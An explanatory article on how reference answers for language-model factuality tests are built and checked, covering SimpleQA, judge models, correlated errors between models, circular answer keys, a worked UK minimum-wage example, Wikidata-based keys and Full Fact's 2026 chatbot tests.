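# Independent fact-checking as ground truth for language model answers, and the risks of checking one model against another

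## What does it mean to mark a language model's answer right or wrong?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions in ordinary words. Some of its answers to factual questions are false, and these read as smoothly as the true ones. To find out how often the model is wrong, an evaluator asks it a set of questions and marks each answer. Such a test has four parts: the question, the answer of the model under test (the candidate), a reference answer that the evaluator has recorded as correct along with the evidence for it, and a marking step that compares the two answers. The reference answers to all the questions form the answer key.

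SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI, uses the company's own model, ChatGPT, to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example question of which Dutch player scored a goal in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. ("In open play" excludes the penalty shoot-out that decided the match.) The reference answer is Wout Weghorst, and a reply that names him is correct with or without the minutes of his goals. The reply "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names both men, even if it hedges about van Dijk. If the model replies that it does not know, or advises the user to look the match up, the grade is "not attempted". One person wrote each question and its reference answer and supplied a link to a supporting web page. A second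 person answered the question without seeing the first person's answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched.

Marking answers used to require no language model. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues liken older tests to school exams, with closed questions that each have one correct answer. For a multiple-choice question, a simple program compares letters. For TriviaQA (2017), a set of quiz-league questions, and Natural Questions (2019), a set of web searches, the program compared text, usually ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. This worked tolerably while systems copied their answers from a document, but much less well once models began to answer in their own words. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) read 150 answers that string matching had marked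 wrong and found that only 62% clearly were. The program had rejected the full name of the actress Kate Mulgrew because the answer key had the short form, and a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center because the key had "florida". Measures of word overlap, borrowed from machine translation, match human judgments of truthfulness poorly. So evaluators began using a second language model, the judge, to compare answers. The method has changed little since SimpleQA. In *Cortex* (2026), the judge is still given the question, the reference answer and the candidate's answer, and asked for one of the same three grades.

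### The fact and the record of it

Ground truth means the facts against which an answer should be judged, such as who scored a goal. A reference answer is somebody's record of a fact. Researchers often use "ground truth" for both, which obscures the fact that records can be wrong. When a third person answered 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions, comparing their answers with the reference answers revealed real faults in 2.8% of the questions, and Wei and colleagues estimated the error rate of the whole test at around 3%. Two reputable websites disagree about the date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a grader using an answer key that lists only one of those years would mark the other wrong, even though it is also correct.

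The gap matters for what a score means. Write *t* for the true answer to a question, *r* for the reference answer and *a* for the candidate's answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which *a* agrees with *t*. No evaluator can compute that directly, since the only access to *t* is through somebody's record of it. What a test reports is the share of questions on which the marking step found that *a* agrees with *r*. The reported share is sure to equal accuracy only if every reference answer is right and the marking makes no mistakes. (Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out, but nobody should count on it.)

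A model's score can change when the answer key does, even if the model stays the same. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA from Google DeepMind. One stage of the cleanup replaced exact numbers in the key with acceptable ranges, so any longitude between 33.7586 and 33.8022 now counts as correct for Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. On the same 1,073 questions, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4, on a scale that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted. The difference of about two points is small, but it is enough to reorder models with close scores.

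In tests of search engines, the answer key is a list of the documents that a person judged relevant. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, writes that any comparison with a key is a measurement "with respect to the answer key, not with respect to the universe". One could instead treat the search engine's output as the truth and score the person against it, and the arithmetic would work just as well. The score can't show which side should be the key, because that depends on how each side arrived at its answers.

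### What makes a check independent

A model may answer from its training alone. Roberts and colleagues named this closed-book question answering, after the student who has to memorise the material before an exam. A tool-using model can instead search the web, query a database or run code before it answers. Evaluators usually test the two abilities separately, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does. In its December 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6% of the closed-book questions and 73.2% of the search questions correctly. The two sets of questions differ, so the gap does not isolate the effect of searching. Either kind of answer can be the one being evaluated, but whether it can be used to check another model depends on how independent it is of that model.

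A check can be independent of the candidate in two senses. It has separate evidence if its evidence does not come from the candidate or a related model. It has separate mistakes if it does not tend to get the same questions wrong in the same way as the candidate. A check can have separate evidence without having separate mistakes. Suppose a popular website misprints a singer's year of birth, a hundred other sites copy it, and two companies train models on those pages. Both models give the misprinted year, even though neither has seen the other's output.

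A human checker who reads one of the hundred copies will make the same mistake, so having a person do the checking is not enough. SimpleQA sensibly required sources from two different web domains for each question, but Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of its 4,326 questions. Cheng and colleagues required a Wikipedia page for every answer in their closed-book test because Wikipedia is probably in every model's training data. That is a fair choice for a test of what models remember, but an error on the page can end up in both the answer key and the model's answer.

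Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match only a third of the time. Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs, and so did pairs of more accurate models, whichever companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

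Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions, since some wrong options tempt everyone, and from errors in the answer key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests further causes: overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and a common basic architecture. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasts overstate the overlap somewhat, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Whatever the cause of a shared error, an evaluator who checks one model against another will see the error confirmed.

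Agreement between models still carries some information. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that a scholarly reference is more likely to exist if several models produce it independently, because invented references vary between attempts while real ones recur. Agreement therefore helps guard against random inventions, but does little against a falsehood that all the models have learned. Disagreement is a useful warning, but deciding who is right requires a reference standard that depends on none of the parties, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out.

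### Where model output can enter a test

A model's output can enter a test when someone writes the answer key, when someone audits the key (reviews it later for wrong, ambiguous or outdated entries), and when someone marks answers against it. The risk differs at each stage and is most serious when the key is being written.

If a model answers six of ten questions correctly and its own answers are used as the key, it scores 100%, because every answer matches itself. It would also score 100% if it had answered only one correctly. A better model that answers all ten correctly scores 60%, because it contradicts the key on four questions. Soboroff warns of this ceiling, which arises because using a model's answers as the key defines that model's performance as perfect, so no system can score higher.

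Nobody would deliberately run such a crude test, and Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) say the same in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* of marking a search engine against its own first ten results. They then tried a milder version with real systems, using a language model to re-sort search results and the same model to score the new order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 when scored using human judgments of relevance.

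An answer key can be circular even when no model was involved in making it. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) examined a test of finding personal data in customer-service messages, each labelled by two people. Where the two disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software had almost always copied the first person's labels into the key. The first person's labels scored 91.62 against that key and 86.67 against one that expert reviewers had made from scratch.

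In practice, the answer key more often comes from a different model than the candidate, so it matters how different the two models are. For the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini wrote both the questions and the reference answers, GPT-5.1 rated a random tenth of them for quality, and judges from three companies marked seven candidates. GPT-5 came first. The paper denies that this is circular because the key-writer, the candidates and the judges have no training pipeline in common, which is hard to accept when GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini come from the same company. It also argues that if a reference answer were wrong, at least one of the three leading candidates would have departed from it, but this assumes that the three do not share the key's errors, which is the point in doubt. GPT-5 may have been the best of the seven, or it may have scored well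 because its answers resemble GPT-5 Mini's, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Cost explains much of the temptation to use a model's answers as ground truth. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which argues against trusting models in this role, used model-generated labels as the truth for 39 of the 54 items in one of its own tests, because the alternative was no test at all. A model can also draft answers for people to check. For their closed-book questions, Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the answers using web search. Three people then checked each answer against the web and discarded what they could neither confirm nor repair, so a wrong draft survives only if it gets past all three. People who see an answer first may still look for support for it, a risk SimpleQA avoided by having its second trainer work without seeing the first answer.

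Haas and colleagues used several search-equipped models to look for conflicts between sources in SimpleQA. In such an audit, a missed error is worse than a false alarm. If a model flags a correct entry, a reviewer only loses some time, provided that a person makes the final decision. If the model makes the same mistake as the answer key, the bad entry survives. Models can still be very good at finding errors that they do not share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at how 37 models answered a test of more than 12,000 questions. Their agreement pointed to faults in the test: on one question all 37 chose the same supposedly wrong option, and on six more 36 of them did.

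Marking is the least demanding of these jobs, because the judge has the reference answer and only has to decide whether two short texts agree. It can still misread them, and some cases would be hard for a person too. One SimpleQA question is how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and one model answered three a minute, which makes 180 an hour. Good judges are still reliable at this task. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached the right verdict on 99.4% of answers when it had the reference answer, and that judging was far less accurate without it. A judge with no reference answer must first work out the right answer itself, so a model is again writing the answer key.

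## How is a reference answer established from official documents and databases?

Someone who looks up the minimum wage for their own use already knows which country they work in, how old they are and what day it is. A language model has only the wording of the question. An evaluator therefore has to put all of that into the question, find an answer that will stand up against any reply a model might give, and keep enough evidence for a stranger to check it later. The work runs roughly in this order:

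1. Word the question so that it has one answer. Wei and colleagues ruled out asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since both Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin would be right. The people writing SimpleQA's questions had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead.
2. Fix the date, the place and the unit. "When" leaves open whether a year will do or the exact day is needed, and the distance between two cities differs by road and by air.
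3. Choose the source closest to the fact.
4. Open that source and archive it. A search engine's extract may come from an older version of the page, and a bare link is worth nothing once the page has gone.
5. Have two people answer separately. The second person sees the question, but neither the first person's answer nor the page it came from.
6. Settle disagreements from the evidence. Each person shows the passage they relied on, and a third person reads both. If the passages conflict and neither source is closer to the fact, drop the question.
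7. Record which variants and ranges count as right. A television episode can go by its number or its title, and a measurement needs a margin. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, a Korean counterpart of SimpleQA, give their judge the example of a paper with 120,000 citations: anything from 118,000 to 122,000 is correct, and 113,000 is not.
8. Set an expiry date, after which nobody uses the answer until someone has looked again.

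For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues avoided the last step by allowing only questions whose answers would not change. For example, a question about Meredith's partner in the series *Grey's Anatomy* had to specify the season, because her partner may change with each new one. They also forbade adding "as of 2023" to a question, which they thought contrived. Restricting questions to fixed answers saves a great deal of upkeep, but it excludes current wages, prices, rules and office-holders, which people often want to know about.

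### Which source is closest to the fact?

A source is close to a fact when little copying or summarising lies between them. In law, a document can itself establish the fact. According to HMRC's *National Minimum Wage rates*, a page in the British tax authority's internal manual, a minister sets the minimum wage in regulations, normally after recommendations from an advisory body, the Low Pay Commission. A web page that gives a different rate from the regulations is therefore wrong, even if it looks official. But the ranking of sources depends on the question, because the same regulations are not evidence of what employers actually pay. Payroll records or a survey would be better sources for that.

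| What the question asks | Closest source | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What the law requires on a given date | The statute or regulation, in the version in force that day | Later amendments; guidance that simplifies the rule |
| Whether a company exists, or who owns a plot of land | The official register | Late or false filings |
| What a program or device does | The maker's technical documentation for that version | Pages about another version; the maker's claims about quality |
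| Every member of a class, such as all winners of a prize | The awarding body's list, or a structured database if there is none | Missing entries |
| What a study found | The study itself, with a systematic review if studies conflict | Summaries in other papers and in press releases |
| A well-known fact about a person or place | The sources that an encyclopedia article cites | Articles with no source for the sentence in question |
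| What happened this week | News reports by people who were there | Corrections; many outlets repeating one agency story |

Evaluators do not always take reference answers from primary sources. After Wikipedia, the most common sources in SimpleQA are the fan wiki host Fandom (410 questions), British university sites (154) and the film database IMDb (121). A fan wiki may be the fullest written record of a television series' plot, but the primary source is the episode itself.

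A scholarly paper is a better source for its own findings than for other people's. *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on false statements by language models, describes SimpleQA's questions as generated by language models. Wei and colleagues, who created SimpleQA, report that people wrote the questions and that ChatGPT only flagged drafts that seemed to break the rules and corrected grammar. An evaluator who relied on *HalluLens* for this point would have recorded a wrong reference answer.

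### A worked example: the minimum wage at 21

Suppose the draft question is "What is the UK minimum wage for a 21-year-old?" The government page *National Minimum Wage and National Living Wage rates* lists at least five possible answers.

| Period | Hourly rate at age 21 (not an apprentice) |
|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | £10.18 |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | £11.44 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | £12.21 |
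| April 2026 to March 2027 | £12.71 |
| From April 2027 | £13.21 (announced) |

If a model learned £12.21 from pages written in 2025, and an evaluator looked up the rate in the summer of 2026 and recorded £12.71, a judge comparing the model's answer with the key will mark it wrong. Both answers are defensible, because each is right for a different date and the question doesn't specify one. A model that searches the web and finds £12.71 will also fail against a key from 2025, even though its answer is the one a user needs today.

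The question also needs to say whether the worker is an apprentice, because a 21-year-old in the first year of an apprenticeship is entitled to only £8 an hour. The name of the wage is ambiguous too, because the legal minimum for people of 21 and over is officially the "National Living Wage", and there is also a voluntary living wage at a different rate. In its note on the 2019 rates, *No 603 The National Minimum Wage (Amendment) Regulations 2019*, Northern Ireland's Labour Relations Agency advised readers to avoid the term for this reason and refer to the statutory rate by age. Farm workers in Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland can also come under separate agricultural minimums. A better question would be: "Under the UK's National Minimum Wage Regulations, what was the minimum hourly rate, in pounds, on 1 June 2026 for a worker who had turned 21 that January and was not an apprentice?"

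The government page gives £12.71 for April 2026. Its table lists the April 2027 rate, £13.21, under the same heading, "Current rates", so a hurried reader in December 2026 could easily copy the wrong figure. The next step is to check the law itself, in the amended version of *The National Minimum Wage Regulations 2015* (2015). Regulation 4 sets the rate at £12.71. Regulation 4A lists the exceptions: £10.85 for workers aged 18 to 20, £8 for those under 18, and £8 for apprentices who are under 19 or in their first 12 months. None of these applies to the worker in the question.

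A checker needs the version of the regulations that applied on the date in question. The original 2015 text, which is still online, set the minimum wage at £6.50 for workers aged 21 and over, and amending regulations change the rates each spring. *The National Minimum Wage (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), available from the free online law library BAILII, replaces "£11.44" in regulation 4 with "£12.21" from 1 April 2025 throughout the UK. A checker can follow these amendments to find the adult rate on any past date without relying on a summary.

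The regulations also contain a rule that is missing from the government's table. Under regulation 4B, a worker's rate for a whole pay period is the one that applied on its first day, and under regulation 6 the period is a month, or less for people paid more often. On Friday 10 April 2026, a 21-year-old paid monthly from the 15th to the 14th is in a pay period that began on 15 March, so the legal minimum is still £12.21. A 21-year-old paid weekly from Monday must get £12.71. Even a question that gives that exact date therefore has two correct answers. By 1 June this is no longer a problem, because no pay period lasts longer than a month. Similarly, someone who turns 21 in the middle of a pay period stays on the lower rate until the next one starts, which is why the question specifies January.

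A second person, working separately, might find £12.71 in the government's press release *National Living Wage increases to £12.71 per hour* (2026) or in *What is the minimum wage* from Acas, the public body that advises on employment disputes. Both restate the regulations, so together with the government page they count as one source, not three. That is not a problem here, because the regulations set the rate, and a second reading still guards against misreading the figure.

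The second person might also find a worse page. WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage Revised in the United Kingdom from 01 April 2026* (2026) gives the right figure but the wrong age. It lists £12.71 for workers aged 23 and over and £10.85 for those aged 18 to 20, so it has no rate for a 21-year-old. The threshold of 23 ended in March 2024. If the two people disagree because of this page, they can resolve it by checking the regulations instead of voting.

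The finished entry holds the question, the answer £12.71, and dated copies of the government page and of regulations 4 to 6. "12.71 pounds" and "£12.71 an hour" also count as correct. The law sets the rate to the penny, so the entry needs no range, and "about £12.50" is wrong. Because the question has a fixed date, the answer doesn't expire. If the evaluator asked for the current rate instead, the entry would have to expire on 31 March 2027.

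### When an official source is wrong, late or self-interested

Public bodies sometimes make copying mistakes. *National Minimum Wage and National Living Wage*, a guide on a public business-advice site for Northern Ireland, gives £12.21 as the rate from April 2024 to March 2025, when the rate was £11.44. £12.21 and the guide's other figures, £10 and £7.55, all took effect in April 2025, so someone probably updated the amounts but not the dates. The WageIndicator page seems to contain a similar mistake, with new amounts beside an old age band. When guidance and legislation conflict, the legislation is better evidence of what the law is. A checker should compare the labels around a number as carefully as the number itself.

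Official sources can also lag behind the news. *It's good to be flexible* (Cominetti, 2026), by an analyst at the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, recounts that the Chancellor announced the £13.21 rate on 28 October 2026, a day after telling *The Times*. But an announced rate is not yet law. The draft regulations for the £12.71 rate went before Parliament on 2 February 2026 and the Commons approved them on 2 March, according to the Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's *National Minimum Wage (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). That debate took place on 17 March, two weeks before the rate took effect. In December 2026, the question "What rate has the government announced for April 2027?" therefore has a firm answer, but "What will the legal minimum be in June 2027?" has only a likely one, so an evaluator should leave the second question out or mark it as provisional.

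Self-interest is harder to spot, because the interested party is often also the best informed. A government department is the authority on the rate it sets, but it has a stake in how many employers seem to obey. A software company knows which settings its program has, but has reasons to overstate how well the program works. An evaluator can rely on such a source for the rate or the settings and look elsewhere for compliance or performance. OpenAI, for example, is the closest source on how its staff and contractors built the SimpleQA test, but it is less impartial about the test's accuracy.

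### How two research teams built their keys

For SimpleQA, OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write questions with short answers. Trainers could keep a question only if they judged that at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, had answered it wrong. This rule made the test difficult, as intended, but it probably also let in some questions with wrong reference answers. If the trainer's own answer is mistaken, a model that answers correctly will look wrong, and the question will seem hard enough to keep.

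The second trainer was the main protection against this. This trainer answered without seeing the first answer, and also judged whether the question had a single indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same. Each question had two to four links, one from the first trainer and the rest from the second. Dropping every question on which the two disagreed was easier and safer than settling the disputes, but it biases a test towards facts on which popular web pages agree.

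OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reports that a third trainer's answers matched the key on 94.4% of a sample of 1,000 questions. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 mismatches by hand. In 15 cases, the ChatGPT grader had wrongly rejected a good answer. In seven, the trainer had answered incompletely, for instance with a year where the question asked for a full date, and in six the trainer had contradicted their own source. Only the other 28 came from faults in the questions or the key, which is a good reason to go back to the evidence before changing either.

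The estimate of about 3%, or some 130 questions in the whole test, is based on those 28 cases. With a sample of 1,000, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 4% because of chance alone. The estimate also assumes that the grader never accepted a wrong match. More importantly, this method can find an error only if the third trainer disagrees with the key. If all three trainers take their answer from the same mistaken page, the error goes uncounted, so the true rate may well be higher. Haas and colleagues later reported incorrect labels in the test.

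Ko and colleagues, from the Korean company Naver and Seoul National University, followed the same plan a year later with questions about Korean culture. They asked question writers for two to four links to reputable sources per question and banned community-written wikis such as NamuWiki, a stricter rule than SimpleQA's. Every answer had to hold as of 31 December 2023. They excluded questions about the current champion of a sport but allowed one about the best player in the 2023 *League of Legends* world final. When a question had several right answers, the writers could ask for all of them. For example, the answer to a question about what the white background of the South Korean flag stands for must include brightness, purity and national spirit.

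The annotators came from two crowdsourcing companies, Selectstar and Flitto, each of which hired two to four people. Workers at one company checked the questions written at the other. This separates writer and checker slightly more than using two people in one office would, because a misreading of the instructions is less likely to affect both. The check removed 338 of the 1,501 questions, which Ko and colleagues report as 77.48% agreement. Researchers in language processing then reviewed the rest and rejected 226 of them, about 19%. The final test has 938 questions (the published counts are off by one), so the two reviews removed more than a third of the original set.

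In the second round, the experts threw out nearly one in five questions that people from another company had already checked and passed. Ko and colleagues say that problems of clarity and timing are easy to miss without experience in the field. Two people who both assume that "when" means the year will agree on the answer and never notice the ambiguity. The expert review may miss some problems too. One question in the paper asks which of Korea's first-generation "new towns" has low density and many garden houses. The answer is Ilsan, but the question, at least in English translation, doesn't specify a measure of density or a date.

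### What databases add, and how they fail

Using two trainers and a handful of links for each question is slow, but a structured database can supply thousands of entries at once. Evaluators probably use Wikidata most. It is a free database that anyone can edit, and it stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a prize, "awarded to", and a person. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) puts its size at over 120 million entities. Many triples carry dates, so a program can look up who held an office in a given year. Some relations come with lists complete enough to use as a set of answers.

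A database also covers facts that a model would be unlikely to write questions about. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) needed 1,400 questions on facts ranging from famous to very obscure. When Li had GPT-5 write candidates, about 82% fell into the two easiest of seven levels, regardless of the difficulty requested. Li points out that a model can only write questions whose answers it has already learned, so its questions can't show where its knowledge ends. Li took 557 questions from Wikidata instead, many of them on the founding years of universities, museums and bridges, and chose subjects by how many people read their Wikipedia articles.

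Database entries can go out of date when they record facts that change, such as an organisation's headquarters, rather than fixed ones, such as its founding year. If the headquarters moves, a model that gives the new address will be marked wrong until a volunteer notices the move and the database is updated. Several museums or bridges may also share a name, so Li added a country, region or year to the question to show which was meant. After filters for shared names and ambiguous labels, 1,311 of the 1,400 questions remained.

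Another of Li's filters, which used the candidates' answers to help decide what went into the key, is more doubtful. It dropped any question that a stronger model got wrong and a weaker one got right, on the theory that such questions are ambiguous. Some will be, but on others the stronger model will simply have made a mistake, and removing those questions makes that model look better than it is.

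The most awkward failure is a correct answer missing from the database. If two people shared a prize and the database lists only one, a model that names the other is right, but the judge will mark it wrong. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this problem in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, because they wanted questions with exactly one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for any person who received a certain award within a range of years, and widening the range adds correct answers. Their test, MACE, has 12,000 such questions in six fields. The answers come from Wikidata in five fields, and a program generates them in the sixth, mathematics.

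No filter can detect a missing entry, so Wang and colleagues looked for signs that someone had maintained the list carefully. They kept awards given to one person a year with no years missing, and offices with a single holder and at least ten recorded years. They dropped countries with fewer than three listed regions, and rivers and languages linked to more than six countries. These rules, together with filters for little-read subjects and broken entries, removed 92.4% of the subjects.

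Two annotators then separately checked each remaining subject for whether each fact was true, whether the list was complete and whether the names matched the right entities. If they disagreed, both presented their evidence, and a senior annotator decided the cases they could not resolve. Their agreement was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance would produce and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. This stage removed another 19% of subjects, but the share varied widely by type. Of the 289 political offices whose dated, apparently complete records had passed the automatic filters, only 159 were left, a loss of 45%.

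Finally, the team re-checked random samples of 50 entries per field until a full round turned up no errors, which took two rounds. That is more checking than most test-makers report, but it can still miss errors. If 5% of a field's entries were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain none of them about one time in thirteen.

*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) switched from Wikidata to YAGO, a stricter, curated subset, after early trials showed that Wikidata's errors could cause correct answers to be marked wrong. YAGO's rules limit the type and number of values each property can have. For example, a birthplace must be a place, and a person can have only one. The rules remove about 28% of Wikidata's triples, though some of those may be true, since a true entry can break a rule. The rules also don't catch a birthplace that is a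 real town but the wrong one. To guard against outdated facts, the paper keeps only YAGO facts that also appear in Wikidata. This catches entries that Wikidata's editors have since corrected, but it isn't an independent check, because YAGO's facts came from Wikidata.

The same problem affects the human checks. Wang and colleagues chose fields whose answers people could verify on Wikipedia, and their annotators compared each triple with Wikidata's own supporting details. But Wikidata imports much of its content from Wikipedia, as Zhao and Takeda note. An error in a Wikipedia table of prize-winners can therefore enter Wikidata and then the answer key, and anyone who checks the answer against the same table will seem to confirm it. The prize-giver's own list of winners would be a separate source, and for most well-known awards it is easy to find online.

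## How do fact-checkers test chatbots on facts that change or depend on place?

Tests such as SimpleQA leave out facts that change, but people also ask chatbots about voting rules, benefit rates and the day's news, where the right answer depends on the date and where the person lives. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran two tests of such questions in 2026, one on civic facts and one on false claims spreading online. In both, its own staff worked out the right answers, so the chatbots being tested had no part in writing the answer key.

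### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, is the first report from the charity's Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. For ten weeks, fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. They then hand-marked the repeated replies to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. An appendix gives the questions and Full Fact's reference answers.

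*AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, an article on the trade news site Disrupts, reports that the benchmark tested five models. They were probably Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five named in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an article about a report on chatbot accuracy that the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber published the same week.

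Full Fact scored the replies on five criteria, which call for different kinds of evidence from the marker.

| Criterion | What Full Fact asks | What the marker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Are the claims accurate, with nothing invented, and true to the evidence? | A reference answer with its sources |
| Timeliness | Is the information current, and does the model recognise when its knowledge may be old? | The current figure, earlier figures and the dates of change |
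| Consistency | Does the model give materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings? | The other replies, and a list of the points that matter |
| Transparency | Does the model cite good sources, admit uncertainty and separate fact from opinion? | A view of which sources are good and how certain the evidence is |
| Civic responsibility | Is the reply balanced on democratic questions, and does it avoid spreading misinformation? | Largely editorial judgement |

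The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented old figures as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. How well they credited their sources varied. In a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

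Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks could produce 1,540 replies per model, but they would cover only 22 subjects. If a model got 18 of the 22 right, its true accuracy on questions of that kind could be anywhere from about 60% to 95%, even if Full Fact had picked the 22 at random. Repeating the questions helps measure how consistent a model is, but does little to show how often it would be wrong on other subjects. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often they make them.

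### What old figures, local rules and changing answers require of the key

Asylum seekers in accommodation that provides meals have received £9.95 a week in support since June 2025. More than a year later, Stirling Council's website still gave £8.86, according to Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026). A chatbot that searched the web and found the council's page could have cited an official source for the outdated figure.

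With an answer key that listed only the current figure, £9.95, a marker could mark £8.86 wrong but couldn't tell whether it was outdated or invented. To tell the difference, the marker needs the old amount and the date it changed. The marker also has to read the sentence around the number, because "it was £8.86 until June 2025" is correct.

A reply can also be partly out of date. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes a chatbot that gave the threshold for declaring political donations as £7,500 for parties and £1,500 for individual candidates. The figure for candidates was still right, but the one for parties had risen to £11,180 the previous November. The reference answer therefore has to list the two figures separately, and the marking rules have to specify how to score a reply that gets only one of them right.

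Rules can also vary by place. A voter at a polling station in England has to show identification in a council election, while a voter in Scotland does not. SimpleQA would have reworded "Do I need ID to vote?" until it had one answer. Full Fact instead expected the chatbots to supply the missing distinctions, which is a fairer test of how they serve the public, since few people name their nation when they ask. This approach requires a reference answer that gives the rule for each nation, and the markers need to know whether a reply with only the English rule counts as wrong or as incomplete.

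Fact-checkers can judge a mistake by the harm it could do. A Scottish voter who brings an unnecessary passport loses nothing, while an English voter who arrives without ID may be unable to vote. An October 2026 US study of voting questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good made this distinction. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a blog summary of a story by the US public broadcaster NPR, reports that 13.9% of the chatbots' answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

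Answers that change between days are easier to detect, because a marker can see that the replies conflict without an answer key. The marker still needs the key to decide whether Sunday's answer or Monday's was right. A model can also give the same wrong answer every day. Sometimes the answer should change, as with the minimum wage each April, so markers have to compare each reply with the facts on the day the model gave it.

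### Asking before and after a fact-check

Claims that have only just begun to spread may have no published reference to check against. In February 2026, Full Fact began putting such claims to chatbots shortly before publishing its own articles about them. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to three of Google's Gemini models, xAI's Grok and ChatGPT. The team asked again after the article was published.

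In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Most of the models treated a fake picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Grok and ChatGPT both wrongly attributed footage of a fire in Glasgow to Tel Aviv.

Of the 39 entries in the list, 33 are for mistakes before publication and six are for mistakes afterwards. One entry can cover several models, so counting each model's answer separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication and seven after. Grok gave 23 of the 60, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models, gave seven. On 12 of the 33 claims, models from different companies made the same mistake. An error rate can't be calculated from these counts because Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked.

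Full Fact's article did not yet exist in the first round, so no model could have relied on it. If a model was wrong then but gave the right answer in the second round and cited the article, the article very probably explains the correction. Grok and one Gemini model did this for a fake image of Jewish charity ambulances on fire and an invented story about the commentator Katie Hopkins in the House of Commons. For the Ryanair picture, every model that had been wrong gave the right answer in the second round.

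Publishing a fact check did not always correct the models, and Full Fact lists five claims on which at least one model repeated its mistake afterwards. Two Gemini models continued to accept a fake picture of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission, while Grok and another Gemini model used Full Fact's work to reject it. Grok also withdrew a false statement about Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York.

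A corrected answer is weaker evidence of the article's influence if the model did not cite it. Other outlets may have debunked the same claim, or the company may have updated the model. Some answers would also have changed anyway, given the variation in the daily benchmark. Asking each question on several days before publication would show how much of the change was due to this variation. The citations show that some correct answers depended on Full Fact's work, so those answers cannot independently confirm it.

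The companies had objections. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the programming interface, not the ChatGPT that most people use, and that the questions had contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. The links matter because 27 of the 33 claims concerned a picture or a video, and a model may not be able to open them. Still, a model that cannot view a picture should answer that it can't, instead of calling the picture real.

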